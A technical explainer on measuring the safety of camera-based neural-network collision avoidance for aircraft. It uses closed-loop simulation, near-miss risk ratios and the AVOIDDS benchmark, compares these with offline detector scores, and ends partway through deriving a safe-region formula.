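# Assuring learned perception for aircraft collision avoidance with closed-loop simulation and safe-region estimation

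## How camera-based collision avoidance works and how its safety is measured

Detect and avoid (DAA) is the onboard function that senses nearby aircraft and selects a manoeuvre to keep clear of them. It supplements or replaces the pilot's lookout. Airliners have carried a radio version for decades, in which aircraft exchange signals and a cockpit display shows the crew whether to climb or descend. A newer version uses a camera and a neural network that finds other aircraft in the image. Engineers can't tell from inspecting a trained network how often it will miss an aircraft or what a miss will lead to, so they measure the safety of the whole aircraft with the network in it, mostly in simulation, and derive the camera system's requirements from the results.

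Collision avoidance is the last of several layers of protection. The first is airspace design, such as having eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The next is instructions from air traffic control or, in less structured airspace, pilots looking out of the window. Automatic collision avoidance systems act mostly in the final minute before a possible collision.

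Together, the layers make mid-air collisions very rare for airliners. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review by Katz, Moss and colleagues, puts the current rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gave one per 100 million. The world's jets now fly more than 75 million hours a year, so 650 million hours is a little under nine years of traffic, and the figure is based on very few accidents. The latest, between a regional jet and a US Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025, was the first anywhere in nine years to involve a jet transport. US general aviation, which is mostly private and light aircraft, has about one collision per 4 million flight hours, roughly 160 times the airliner rate. The 2025 review attributes the difference to reliance on pilots' eyesight, dense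 traffic near airports and aircraft without collision avoidance equipment, among other things.

### Why cameras

Radio-based collision avoidance depends on the other aircraft's transponder, a radio that automatically replies to interrogation signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude. The system used on airliners gives no protection against aircraft without a working transponder, according to a 2011 booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Gliders and ultralights may not carry one. Pilots on a crewed aircraft can spot some of these aircraft by eye, but an uncrewed aircraft needs another way to detect them.

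Radar can also detect an intruding aircraft, and it works better than a camera in cloud or darkness. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Technologies that separate crewed and uncrewed aircraft* says that cameras detect wires and small drones that return little radar energy, but fog, glare and cluttered backgrounds degrade them. Cameras can also fail abruptly, whereas radar tends to get worse gradually. According to the article, designers of military aircraft rarely rely on cameras alone.

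After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, developers tried passive systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. The FAA booklet calls these concepts impractical, chiefly because two aircraft avoiding each other need matching manoeuvres, which require a dependable radio link. A camera does not provide this link. The lack of a link matters less when the other aircraft is a glider with no avoidance computer, although the glider's pilot may still swerve.

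### One encounter, step by step

*AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) provides 72,000 synthetic images of aircraft and a simulator that flies a camera-equipped aircraft, the ownship, through close encounters with an aircraft it must avoid, the intruder. In the simulator, both fly at 60 to 70 m/s on nearly head-on courses, and without avoidance they would be closest 40 seconds into a 50-second run.

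At each time step, the simulation places both aircraft in X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator with photorealistic graphics, and captures the view from the ownship's camera. The detector, a neural network of the YOLOv8 family, draws a box around anything in the image that it classifies as an aircraft. If there is a box, the next component supplies a state estimate, which describes where the intruder is relative to the ownship and how it is moving. The avoidance logic uses this estimate to choose an advisory such as climb, descend or "clear of conflict". The ownship follows the advisory for one step while the intruder also moves, and the simulation captures the next image from their new positions.

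The state estimate is the weak point in this account. A real camera system would have to estimate distance and speed from the images, which is hard, or get them from another sensor. In AVOIDDS, the camera only has to detect the intruder, and the system then interrogates the intruder for its position. The safety results therefore reflect missed and late detections but not errors in estimating distance from images.

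Late detections can be fatal. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 65 m/s, close at 130 m/s. The designers of the airliner system expect a pilot to react within five seconds, accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity and reach a climb rate of 1,500 ft/min. Once the manoeuvre starts, climbing 100 ft takes about 5.5 seconds. To gain those 100 ft by the time the aircraft are 500 ft apart horizontally, the pilot must start climbing at a range of about 870 m and receive the advisory at about 1.5 km. A first detection at 600 m would be too late, even if the climb began immediately. Lower closing speeds leave more time. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that ViSafe, a vision-only system that Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2025, flew safely at closing speeds of about 90 mph, less than a third of the speed in this example.

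A test is closed loop when the detector's outputs steer the aircraft and so change what the camera sees next. A climb moves the intruder lower in the frame, and if the nose pitches up far enough, the intruder leaves the frame. Missing the intruder in one frame may not matter if the detector finds it in the next, but it may also delay the climb until it is too late to avoid a collision. Testing the detector on a fixed set of images does not capture these effects.

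### How the logic picks a manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the radio system on today's airliners, uses hand-written rules. It divides the distance to the intruder by the closing speed to estimate the time until closest approach, and makes a similar calculation for altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, the thresholds in the FAA booklet are 40 seconds for a traffic alert, which prompts the crew to look for the intruder, and 25 seconds for a resolution advisory, which instructs them to manoeuvre. For the two light aircraft above, 25 seconds corresponds to a range of 3.25 km. The logic then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with the five-second pilot delay, and normally selects the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that still achieves the required separation, which is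 350 ft in this altitude band. The projections assume that everyone flies predictably. That assumption failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory and the two aircraft collided. The rules are also hard to fix, because changing one can alter collision risk and alert rates in ways that take extensive analysis to predict.

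ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, replaces the rules with a table of costs that a computer works out in advance. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) attributes the difficulty of the problem to noisy sensors and to variation in how pilots and aircraft behave, and the table takes both into account. Its designers divide the possible situations into a finite grid and assign a large cost to collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of collision and works backwards. For each situation and advisory, it averages the costs of the possible next situations, weighted by probability. In an invented example, a collision costs 1, an alert costs 0.01, and the probability of collision is 0.001 after climbing now and 0.02 after waiting.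 Climbing then has an expected cost of 0.011 and waiting 0.02, so the table favours climbing. Earlier in the encounter, when the probability of collision after waiting is only 0.005, waiting has the lower expected cost. In flight, the software looks up the costs for every situation the aircraft might plausibly be in, weights them by how likely each situation is, and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. EASA, the European regulator, accepts either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, the variant meant to replace it.

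Five variables make up a situation in the vertical version of the table:

- the relative altitude of the two aircraft;
- the ownship's vertical rate;
- the intruder's vertical rate;
- the previous advisory, without which the table could not charge for a reversal;
- the time to loss of horizontal separation.

Vertical advisories cannot change the horizontal motion, so the designers compress all of it into the last input, a single countdown, which keeps the table small enough to compute. These inputs are hard for a camera system to supply because a single image contains neither the intruder's vertical rate nor the countdown.

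Katz and colleagues show a simplified example of the table in which the best action just before a collision is to issue no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would still help. A detector that first finds the intruder in that region has found it too late to help. The AVOIDDS simulator uses VerticalCAS, an open-source logic loosely modelled on the vertical part of ACAS X.

### Near misses, risk ratio and alerts

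Collisions are too rare to count, and simulating them would require the exact shape of each aircraft, so engineers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically, so a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision. If that holds for light aircraft, one collision per 4 million hours implies more than one NMAC per 400,000 hours.

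An encounter is a stretch of flight in which two aircraft come close. An encounter model is a probability distribution over how the two move during it, usually fitted to radar tracks, from which a simulator can draw any number of encounters. Simulating the same encounters with and without the avoidance system gives the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0 means that no NMACs occur with the system, and 1 means that the system does not reduce their probability. The ratio can in principle exceed 1, because an avoidance manoeuvre can cause an NMAC that would not otherwise have happened. According to the FAA booklet, TCAS does induce some NMACs, but the total with TCAS is under a tenth of the total without it. The simulation studies that Katz and colleagues cite find that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about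 8 (a risk ratio of roughly 0.125) when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 (roughly 0.016) when both do and both crews comply.

Smyers and colleagues report that with their main detector, 14.3% of encounters ended in an NMAC. They chose the encounters so that every one would be an NMAC without avoidance, so the denominator of the risk ratio is 1 and the ratio is 0.143. Its closeness to the 0.125 for TCAS means little, because the TCAS figure comes from a model of real US traffic, while the AVOIDDS encounters are all straight-line and nearly head-on.

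A system that ordered a climb for every object it detected would have few NMACs, but it would alert too often to be useful. AVOIDDS therefore also reports the alert rate, which is the fraction of time steps with an advisory other than "clear of conflict". The main detector's alert rate was 0.187, or about nine seconds of a 50-second run. Regulators and pilots care more about alerts in encounters that were never dangerous, because crews who get them learn to distrust the system. AVOIDDS has no such encounters, so its alert rate cannot measure how often these nuisance alerts occur.

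### Scoring the detector alone

Computer vision has its own measures, which require only labelled images to test the detector on. For example, a detector might be given ten images that each contain one aircraft. It draws nine boxes, eight on aircraft and one on a cloud, and misses two aircraft. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, 8/9 or 0.89. Recall is the share of aircraft found, 8/10 or 0.80. A box counts as right if it overlaps the hand-drawn or computer-generated label by more than a set amount.

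Each box also has a confidence score, and users can adjust the minimum score at which a box counts. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more aircraft and usually mistakes more clouds for aircraft. Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds. If the nine boxes are ranked by confidence and the cloud comes eighth, the first seven boxes are all aircraft, each found at a precision of 1. The eighth aircraft is in the ninth box, where precision is 8/9. The two missed aircraft contribute zero. Averaging over all ten aircraft gives (7 + 0.89)/10, or about 0.79. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this number over the object classes, and often over several overlap requirements too. When aircraft are the only class, averaging over classes changes nothing.

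The main detector had a precision of 0.997, a recall of 0.907 and an mAP of 0.866 on the 7,200 AVOIDDS images held back from training. With this detector, one in seven encounters still ended in an NMAC.

### How far to trust a simulated rate

The 14.3% is an estimate from Monte Carlo simulation. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe the method for radio-based systems. The simulation moves the aircraft according to the encounter model, applies models of the sensors and the avoidance algorithm, and records the outcome. If k of n simulated encounters end in failure, the estimated failure probability is p = k/n. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) estimates the safety of each candidate camera design from simulated failures of this kind.

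Another n encounters would give a slightly different k. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For AVOIDDS, p is 0.143 and n is 8,640, so the standard error is √(0.143 × 0.857/8,640), or about 0.0038. Taking two standard errors on either side gives a range of roughly 13.5% to 15.1% for the true rate, with about 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes four times as many encounters, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

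Small probabilities take many more simulated encounters to estimate, because the error must be small relative to p. This relative error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so a relative error of 10% takes about a hundred failures. At an NMAC probability of one in a billion, observing that many failures would take a hundred billion simulated encounters on average.

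The formula accounts only for random variation between batches of encounters. In AVOIDDS, both aircraft fly straight until the ownship reacts, so extra runs cannot show what happens when the intruder turns.

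## Why a detector's test score does not show that the aircraft is safe

A detector's score on a test set is an average over separate images, all weighted equally. In flight the images come in sequence, and the most important are those taken while there is still time to avoid a collision. A detector can therefore score well and still let the aircraft get too close to other aircraft. A change in training can also make the aircraft much safer without changing the detector's score.

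### Misses differ in their consequences

When two aircraft are closing head-on at 130 m/s, a detector that misses the intruder in one frame at 3 km has more than 20 seconds to find it in another, so the miss does no harm. A miss at 100 m makes no difference either, because the aircraft are less than a second apart and no manoeuvre would prevent the NMAC. The dangerous misses happen between these distances, when the ownship can get clear only if it starts to manoeuvre immediately.

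In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), Corso, Katz and colleagues tested how much this matters. They calculated how much a missed detection would add to the collision risk in each situation, then trained YOLOv5 detectors on 10,000 simulated images each. For some detectors, the images placed the intruder uniformly at random in the camera's view. For others, they sampled more images from situations where a miss would add more risk. They then ran each detector through 1,000 simulated encounters, counting a near mid-air collision (NMAC) whenever the two aircraft came within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically.

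The detectors trained on high-risk situations had 33% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs). When the training objective also penalised dangerous misses more heavily, the reduction was 37%. On a separate set of 1,000 test images, recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 with either method, and precision stayed between 0.77 and 0.79. These differences in recall and precision are within the variation between training runs.

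Precision and recall gave no reason to prefer the safer detectors, even though those detectors led to a third fewer near mid-air collisions. That is a large difference, although the evidence comes from only three training runs per method and straight-line encounters around a single airport. The choice of test images partly explains why the scores did not show this difference. The images spread the intruder evenly over the camera's view, and a test set that concentrated on situations where detection errors are most dangerous might have shown a difference between the detectors.

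### A late detection counts as a success

A detection counts as fully correct on a test set even if the intruder is already too close to avoid. At a closing speed of 130 m/s, an intruder at 500 m is 3.8 seconds away. The 100 ft climb in the earlier example takes 5.5 seconds. The ownship rises 12 m in the 3.1 seconds it takes to reach the full climb rate, and the remaining 18.6 m takes another 2.4 seconds. In 5.5 seconds the aircraft close by about 720 m, which is more than the 500 m between them.

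Even if an autopilot starts the climb at once, the detector therefore has to find the intruder by about 720 m for the ownship to be 100 ft higher when the two meet. Preventing the NMAC requires detection by 870 m, as calculated earlier, because the ownship must gain that height before the two are within 500 ft horizontally.

In the AVOIDDS test set, only 2,715 of the 7,200 images (38%) show an intruder more than 500 m away. Smyers and colleagues drew the distances from probability distributions that favour short ranges, which imply that the intruder is beyond 720 m in about 18% of the images and beyond 870 m in 11%. Only about 1% show an intruder beyond 1.5 km, where a pilot who takes five seconds to react would need the advisory. The mix of distances in a real approach is very different. In a head-on encounter, for example, the ownship spends less than 4 of the last 40 seconds within 500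 m of the intruder.

The main AVOIDDS detector had a recall of 0.983 within 150 m, 0.960 between 150 and 500 m, and 0.818 beyond 500 m. Its overall recall of 0.907 is based mostly on images in which a first detection would come too late, given the timing above.

Two detectors can have the same recall but miss intruders at different distances. In an invented example, each detector misses 800 of the 7,200 images, so both have a recall of 0.889. Detector A misses only intruders beyond 500 m, and it misses 29% of those. Detector B misses only nearer intruders, so it finds all the distant ones and gives the ownship its best chance to climb in time.

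The 720 m figure describes a hard case, with both aircraft at exactly the same altitude. In AVOIDDS, the aircraft would pass up to 30 m apart vertically, and typically 15 m, without any manoeuvre. An ownship that already has 15 m needs only another 15.5 m, which takes 3.6 seconds, or about 470 m at the same closing speed (620 m to prevent the NMAC). Many encounters also have the aircraft meeting at an angle, which lowers the closing speed to as little as about 100 m/s. If the detector first finds the intruder at 600 m, the ownship will still resolve a good share of such encounters.

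The distance at which a detection comes too late also depends on closing speed. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a test of a vision-only system with an intruder at 108 km/h and an ownship at 36 km/h. Head-on, those two would close at 40 m/s, and a 5.5-second climb would require detection by 220 m. A detection at 400 m would be early in that encounter but late between two light aircraft closing at 130 m/s. A single image doesn't contain the closing speed, so no method of scoring single images can distinguish these cases unless the speed is added.

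### Frames in a sequence depend on one another

Recall counts each image separately, but successive frames in flight are nearly identical. Two aircraft flying straight towards a collision keep a constant bearing, so the intruder stays at almost the same point in the image. If it blends into a hillside in one frame, it will probably blend in again in the next. A detector that misses one frame in ten at random usually finds the intruder in the frame after a miss. A detector that misses ten frames in a row and then finds the intruder in the next ninety has the same recall, but by the time it finds the intruder, it may be too late to climb.

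The test images in AVOIDDS can't show runs of misses, because Smyers and colleagues chose the position, weather and time of day separately for each image. Runs of misses do occur in their simulator, because it feeds the detector successive views of one encounter, but the reported NMAC and alert rates don't show them. When calculating risk, Corso and colleagues assume that the chance of a miss depends only on the current situation, not on earlier misses. The mechanism is clear, but neither study measures how long the runs last, so their effect on NMACs is still unknown.

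The ownship's manoeuvres also change the images. After a climb, the intruder may appear against the ground instead of the sky. Smyers and colleagues note that older vision methods could not find aircraft below the horizon. Neural networks can, but the main detector still had a lower mAP for intruders below the ownship (0.847) than for those above it (0.884). A climb can therefore make the next detection harder. The size of the effect depends on the detector, as a second one they trained scored 0.764 below and 0.763 above.

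The test images also show aircraft from all sides, because Smyers and colleagues gave both aircraft random headings. In the simulated encounters, the intruder flies roughly towards the camera, so it appears as a small frontal outline. Even a perfectly measured test score would therefore reflect a different mix of views from the one the aircraft meets in these encounters.

### Two detectors in AVOIDDS

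AVOIDDS lets researchers compare test scores directly with simulated safety. Its 72,000 images are divided equally among six cloud types, three aircraft types and four regions around US airports, with times between 08:00 and 17:00. Smyers and colleagues trained their main detector on all 64,800 training images. They trained an alternative detector with the same architecture on 6,944 images from around Palo Alto with little cloud and no late-afternoon light. They then tested each detector in 8,640 simulated encounters, 30 for each of the 288 combinations of cloud, region, time of day and aircraft type.

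| | Main detector | Alternative detector |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 64,800 | 6,944 |
| Precision | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Recall | 0.907 | 0.928 |
| mAP | 0.866 | 0.764 |
| NMAC rate | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| Alert rate | 0.187 | 0.191 |

The main detector is safer, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The two NMAC rates have standard errors of 0.0038 and 0.0040, so their difference has a standard error of √(0.0038² + 0.0040²), or about 0.0055. The observed difference is 0.022, which is four times its standard error.

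Precision and mAP rank the two detectors in the right order, and recall ranks them in the wrong order. This doesn't show that mAP is a good guide to safety or that recall is a bad one, because with only two detectors, a meaningless measure would get the order right half the time.

### Which threshold the recall figures refer to

Recall depends on the confidence threshold, but Smyers and colleagues do not state which thresholds they used for their recall figures and in their simulator. They used software from the company Ultralytics. According to Ultralytics' current documentation, *YOLO Performance Metrics*, which covers a later version, the software by default reports precision and recall at the threshold that maximises the F1 score. This score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. A reply in the forum thread *Manually Calculated Metrics in YOLOv8* describes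 the same rule for the family of detectors in AVOIDDS.

The published numbers are consistent with the software picking a new threshold for each subset of images. The test set has 2,400 images of each aircraft type, so at one fixed threshold the main detector's recalls for the three types would have to average 0.907. They average 0.910, a small difference but more than rounding can produce.

If each detector's recall refers to its own best threshold, the two figures describe detectors at different thresholds. The alternative detector's threshold was permissive, since its precision and recall imply about 880 false boxes on the 7,200 images, compared with about 20 for the main detector. The simulator may have run both detectors at another threshold, perhaps a shared one. Ultralytics mentions 0.25 as closer to ordinary use than the 0.001 it uses to calculate mAP. At a shared threshold, the alternative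 detector could easily find fewer aircraft than the main one. The wrong ranking may therefore come from how the software reports recall, so it is poor evidence that recall is misleading.

mAP avoids this difficulty because it covers all thresholds, but it can also depend on how tightly the boxes fit. Tightness does not affect safety in AVOIDDS, because the simulator does not take the intruder's position from the box. A detector with a precision of 0.997 at a recall of 0.907 must have an average precision of at least their product, about 0.90, if the overlap requirement stays the same. The published mAP is 0.866, so it almost certainly also averages over stricter overlap requirements, which reward tighter boxes.

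### Reversals between conditions

Smyers and colleagues also compare test scores with NMAC rates under different conditions, and conclude that test scores do not precisely predict performance in flight. Both detectors scored best on images of the Boeing 737, yet its NMAC rate fell between those of the two smaller aircraft. However, the rates for single conditions come from fewer encounters, and most of the differences between them are small enough that chance would often produce them. The following comparisons use the main detector, and the last column divides the difference in NMAC rate by its standard error.

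| Conditions | mAP | NMAC rate | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 / King Air | 0.983 / 0.852 | 0.141 / 0.132 | 1.0 |
| Clear / stratus cloud | 0.856 / 0.783 | 0.158 / 0.142 | 1.2 |
| Late afternoon / morning | 0.846 / 0.872 | 0.149 / 0.140 | 0.8 |
| Cessna / King Air | 0.750 / 0.852 | 0.157 / 0.132 | 2.7 |

The only difference in the table that stands out from chance is between the Cessna and the King Air, and there the aircraft with the better test score also has fewer NMACs. The Boeing and clear-sky results, in which a better score goes with a worse NMAC rate, could be due to chance. So could the low mAP and high NMAC rate in late afternoon, which Smyers and colleagues give as an example of the two measures agreeing.

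Across all 17 conditions, the correlation between the main detector's mAP and the NMAC rate is about −0.35, where −1 would mean that the NMAC rate falls in a perfectly straight line as mAP rises. Without the Cessna, it is −0.07. This doesn't mean mAP is useless, because apart from the aircraft types, the NMAC rates vary so little between conditions that mAP has hardly anything to predict.

Within two standard errors, the NMAC rate for the Boeing could be anywhere from 0.9 percentage points below the King Air's to 2.7 points above it. The much higher mAP for the Boeing therefore reduced the NMAC rate by about one point at most. The detector evidently detected the Boeing earlier or more often, since the system issued alerts in 28% of time steps, against 16% for the King Air. Earlier detection should have prevented more NMACs, unless many of the remaining ones have some other cause.

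The camera's field of view may have caused some of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). At the most oblique courses in the encounter model, an intruder flying at the same speed as the ownship sits about 40° to the side of the ownship's nose. The avoidance logic may also have caused some. Smyers and colleagues report results only for their two detectors. A run with perfect detection would show how many of the NMACs any detector could have prevented.

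Comparing Palo Alto with Boston shows more clearly that mAP can fall without the aircraft becoming less safe. The alternative detector was trained only on data from Palo Alto, and its mAP drops from 0.865 there to 0.722 around Boston. Recall stays about the same (0.934 and 0.938) while precision falls from 0.984 to 0.819, so the drop in mAP comes largely from false boxes. These don't stop the ownship from avoiding a real intruder, and the NMAC rate is 0.160 in Palo Alto and 0.163 in Boston, a difference well within chance.

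AVOIDDS provides good evidence that a detector can score very well on tests and still leave a high rate of NMACs, and that mAP can change a lot while that rate changes little. It does not provide good evidence that a detector with a higher score is ever more dangerous than one with a lower score.

### Comparisons from self-driving research

Studies of self-driving cars have compared many more than two models. Most of these studies score a planner, which turns sensor data into a path or steering commands, so their results apply to aircraft detectors only by analogy. An offline, or open-loop, score measures how closely the planner's output matches what a human or expert driver did in recorded data. A closed-loop score measures how well the planner drives when it controls the car, usually in a simulator.

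*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with the same offline error could drive very differently. Choosing the test data and error measure more carefully made the offline score a much better guide to how well a model drives.

That improvement did not carry over well to harder driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a planner on longer routes with traffic. Two measures that had done well in 2018 had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the closed-loop driving score, and the best existing measure reached 0.61. The paper's new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the planner's repeated predictions disagree, reached 0.69, which accounts for only about half of the variation in driving score. Its weights were tuned, so the gain may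 be smaller on new planners. On long outdoor runs with a small remote-controlled car, a plain average of steering and throttle errors predicted the driving score better than the new measure did.

Offline scores predict driving performance better when they check for what matters in driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners that had driven in the Bench2Drive simulator benchmark. Across seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the reference path in the recorded data correlated only weakly with driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of numbers they print yield about −0.14, and neither value differs reliably from zero.

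They then looked at NAVSIM, an offline benchmark that checks a four-second plan for collisions, for leaving the road and for lack of progress. Across eight planners, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. This is the strongest evidence for offline testing in these studies, but much of the correlation comes from the three planners with the lowest offline scores, which also drove worst, in the same order. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.6. Eight planners is also a small sample, and Wang and colleagues put the variation between repeated runs of one planner at about 5 points out of 100.

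One of the eight, SafeDrive, had the best offline collision score but came fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. However, they also say that the scoring rules behind these results count slow driving separately, so penalties for running out of time are the more likely part of that explanation. Either way, a closed-loop driving score combines safety with progress, so a low score does not necessarily mean more crashes, just as a high alert rate in an aircraft does not mean more NMACs.

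Offline scores may also predict closed-loop performance well among versions of one model. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the robotaxi company Waymo in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as offline error fell within one family of planners. They add that this relationship does not hold between families. *iPad*, a 2025 paper on a planner of that name, reports that across 20 saved stages of training, the overall offline score rose with closed-loop performance, while the offline collision scores fell. The paper suggests that this is because recorded cars do not react to the planner as real drivers do.

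There is less evidence on detectors themselves. Aich and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 3D object detection for cars in which a composite detection score correlated better with driving performance. This study is closer to the aircraft case than any comparison of planners, and it gives some reason to think a well-chosen detection score could be useful.

Offline scores separate poor models from good ones more reliably than they rank the good ones. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners, and the one with the largest offline error also drove worst. But two better planners, UniAD and VAD, ranked in a different order in the offline and closed-loop tests. The five strongest planners in Wang and colleagues' comparison show the same pattern. This matters for aircraft because a developer choosing a detector will mostly be choosing among good ones.

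Offline and closed-loop results would still disagree to some extent, however carefully the offline score was designed. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that offline tests place a planner in situations that an expert driver got into, whereas in a closed loop the planner must handle situations that its own actions created. The survey recommends using at least one test on recorded data and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

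Closed-loop tests need checking as well. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls them the more faithful measure of driving, but questions whether Bench2Drive's comfort check still measures what its designers intended. For aircraft, developers can reasonably use test images to reject poor detectors and to track successive versions of one detector. They still have to test the detector in closed loop to learn how often encounters end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

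## From an aviation safety target to a limit on the camera system

A closed-loop simulation gives the rate at which encounters end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). To judge whether that rate is low enough, engineers start from an acceptable number of collisions per flight hour, calculate the risk ratio the avoidance system must achieve, and then work out which camera systems are good enough for it to do so.

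### From collisions per hour to a risk ratio

The collision rate is a product of three numbers:

collisions per flight hour = would-be NMACs per flight hour × risk ratio × probability of collision given an NMAC

Would-be NMACs are those that would occur if the avoidance system were off but all other protection, such as air traffic control, still worked. Multiplying them by the risk ratio gives the NMACs that occur with the system on. The final probability is needed because only some of these are collisions.

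Suppose an aircraft would have 10⁻⁴ NMACs per hour without the system, and one NMAC in ten is a collision. A risk ratio of 0.3 then gives 10⁻⁴ × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, or one every 333,000 hours. This rate is 12 times that of US general aviation.

Solving for the risk ratio gives the limit that the system must meet:

maximum risk ratio = acceptable collisions per hour / (would-be NMACs per hour × probability of collision given an NMAC)

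The aircraft in this example would need a risk ratio of 0.025 to match general aviation's rate of one collision per 4 million hours. In emptier airspace with a tenth as many would-be NMACs, a risk ratio of 0.25 would be enough. Choosing where to fly can therefore help meet the safety target as much as a large improvement in the camera would.

The rate of would-be NMACs is hard to measure because radar records show NMACs between crewed aircraft whose pilots were looking out, whereas an uncrewed aircraft has only the system itself to look out for traffic. To support an FAA safety review, *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022) simulates aircraft that meet the requirements of RTCA, a US avionics standards body. It reports risk ratios but not hourly rates, which would first require agreement on what counts as an encounter.

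The probability of collision given an NMAC depends on the size of the aircraft. Serres and colleagues describe a simple test in which two aircraft collide if they are closer horizontally than the sum of their half-wingspans and closer vertically than the sum of their half-heights. Suppose that two aircraft in level flight pass each other at a random position within the NMAC limits of 500 ft and 100 ft. Two Boeing 737s, each about 118 ft across and 41 ft high, would collide with a probability of (118/500) × (41/100), or about 0.1. For two Cessna 172s, each about 36 ft across and 9 ft high, the probability is only 0.0065.

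With this lower probability, the risk ratio needed to match general aviation rises from 0.025 to about 0.38. The true probability may be higher, because pilots favour the same routes and altitudes and real traffic is therefore not spread randomly. A risk-ratio limit is hard to interpret without the assumptions about traffic and aircraft size used to derive it.

### The camera's share of the limit

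The risk ratio in the formula is an average over all would-be NMACs, and the camera may be responsible for only some of them. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and 60% of would-be NMACs involve aircraft with transponders, for which a radio-based system achieves a risk ratio of 0.1. These contribute 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the average. The other 40% can contribute the remaining 0.14, so the camera system must achieve a risk ratio of at most 0.14/0.4 = 0.35.

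The risk ratio limit of 0.35 must cover all the camera's encounters, including those in which it can't detect the intruder. If cloud or darkness hides the intruder in a fifth of them, the system prevents no collisions there, so the risk ratio for that fifth is 1. The risk ratio in the other four-fifths must then be at most (0.35 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.19. An operator who doesn't fly in poor visibility could keep the limit at 0.35.

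Equipment failures have the same effect as fog. Serres and colleagues simulate only working equipment and leave failures to a separate analysis by MITRE, a US research organisation. A simulation in clear air with a working camera should therefore have a stricter limit than the aircraft as a whole.

### What the threshold γ means

Simulations of candidate camera designs usually report a failure probability rather than a risk ratio. In their 2023 study, Katz and colleagues write it as P_fail(η), the probability that an encounter ends in failure when the perception system has performance characteristics η. A design is safe if

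P_fail(η) < γ

where γ (gamma) is the safety threshold. How γ relates to the risk ratio depends on which encounters the simulator generates. If a share b of them would be NMACs without the system, then

γ = maximum risk ratio × b

In AVOIDDS, every encounter would be an NMAC without avoidance, so b is 1 and γ equals the maximum risk ratio. More realistic encounter sets include many harmless passes, so b is lower. Serres and colleagues describe three sets of encounters near airports, one for each type of uncrewed aircraft they simulate, in which about 3.6%, 5.9% and 8.7% of encounters are NMACs without avoidance. For a maximum risk ratio of 0.3, γ would be 0.011, 0.018 and 0.026. A design that failed in 3% of the encounters in the set with the fewest NMACs would have a risk ratio of 0.83, which means it would reduce NMACs by only about 17%.

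Katz and colleagues use γ = 0.3 in their aircraft example, but they don't state what share of their encounters would end in an NMAC without the system. The threshold allows a risk ratio of up to 0.3 if all of them would, and up to 0.6 if only half would.

Simulating only would-be NMACs is efficient, but it misses the NMACs that the system can cause in otherwise safe encounters. For example, 50 of 1,000 encounters might be NMACs without the system. With the system, 10 of those 50 are still NMACs, and unnecessary manoeuvres cause 8 more among the other 950. The risk ratio is 18/50, or 0.36. Simulating only the original 50 would give 10/50, or 0.2, and the design would wrongly pass a limit of 0.3.

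Serres and colleagues simulated aircraft that combined ground radar with transponder-based sensors and found that NMACs caused by the system itself can make up most of the risk. When γ comes from dangerous encounters alone, engineers therefore need to set it below the maximum risk ratio or run a second set of encounters to count these NMACs.

### From γ to permitted combinations

The last step is to find the safe region, which is the set of all η for which P_fail(η) is below γ. In the 2023 study, η consists of three numbers: the maximum distance at which the detector can find an intruder, its reliability at close range, and the camera's horizontal field of view. Simulation can only estimate P_fail, so Katz and colleagues accept a value of η only when P_fail is sufficiently likely to be below γ.

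A simplified, invented example shows what a safe region looks like. Two aircraft close head-on at 130 m/s. As calculated earlier, an ownship on autopilot must detect the intruder by 870 m to prevent the NMAC. The camera takes one image per second, which gives it one useful look for every 130 m of detection range beyond 870 m. A 100° lens has the intruder in view in 95% of encounters, and a 60° lens in 80%. If each look finds a visible intruder with probability p, independently of the others, then

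P_fail = 1 − v × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

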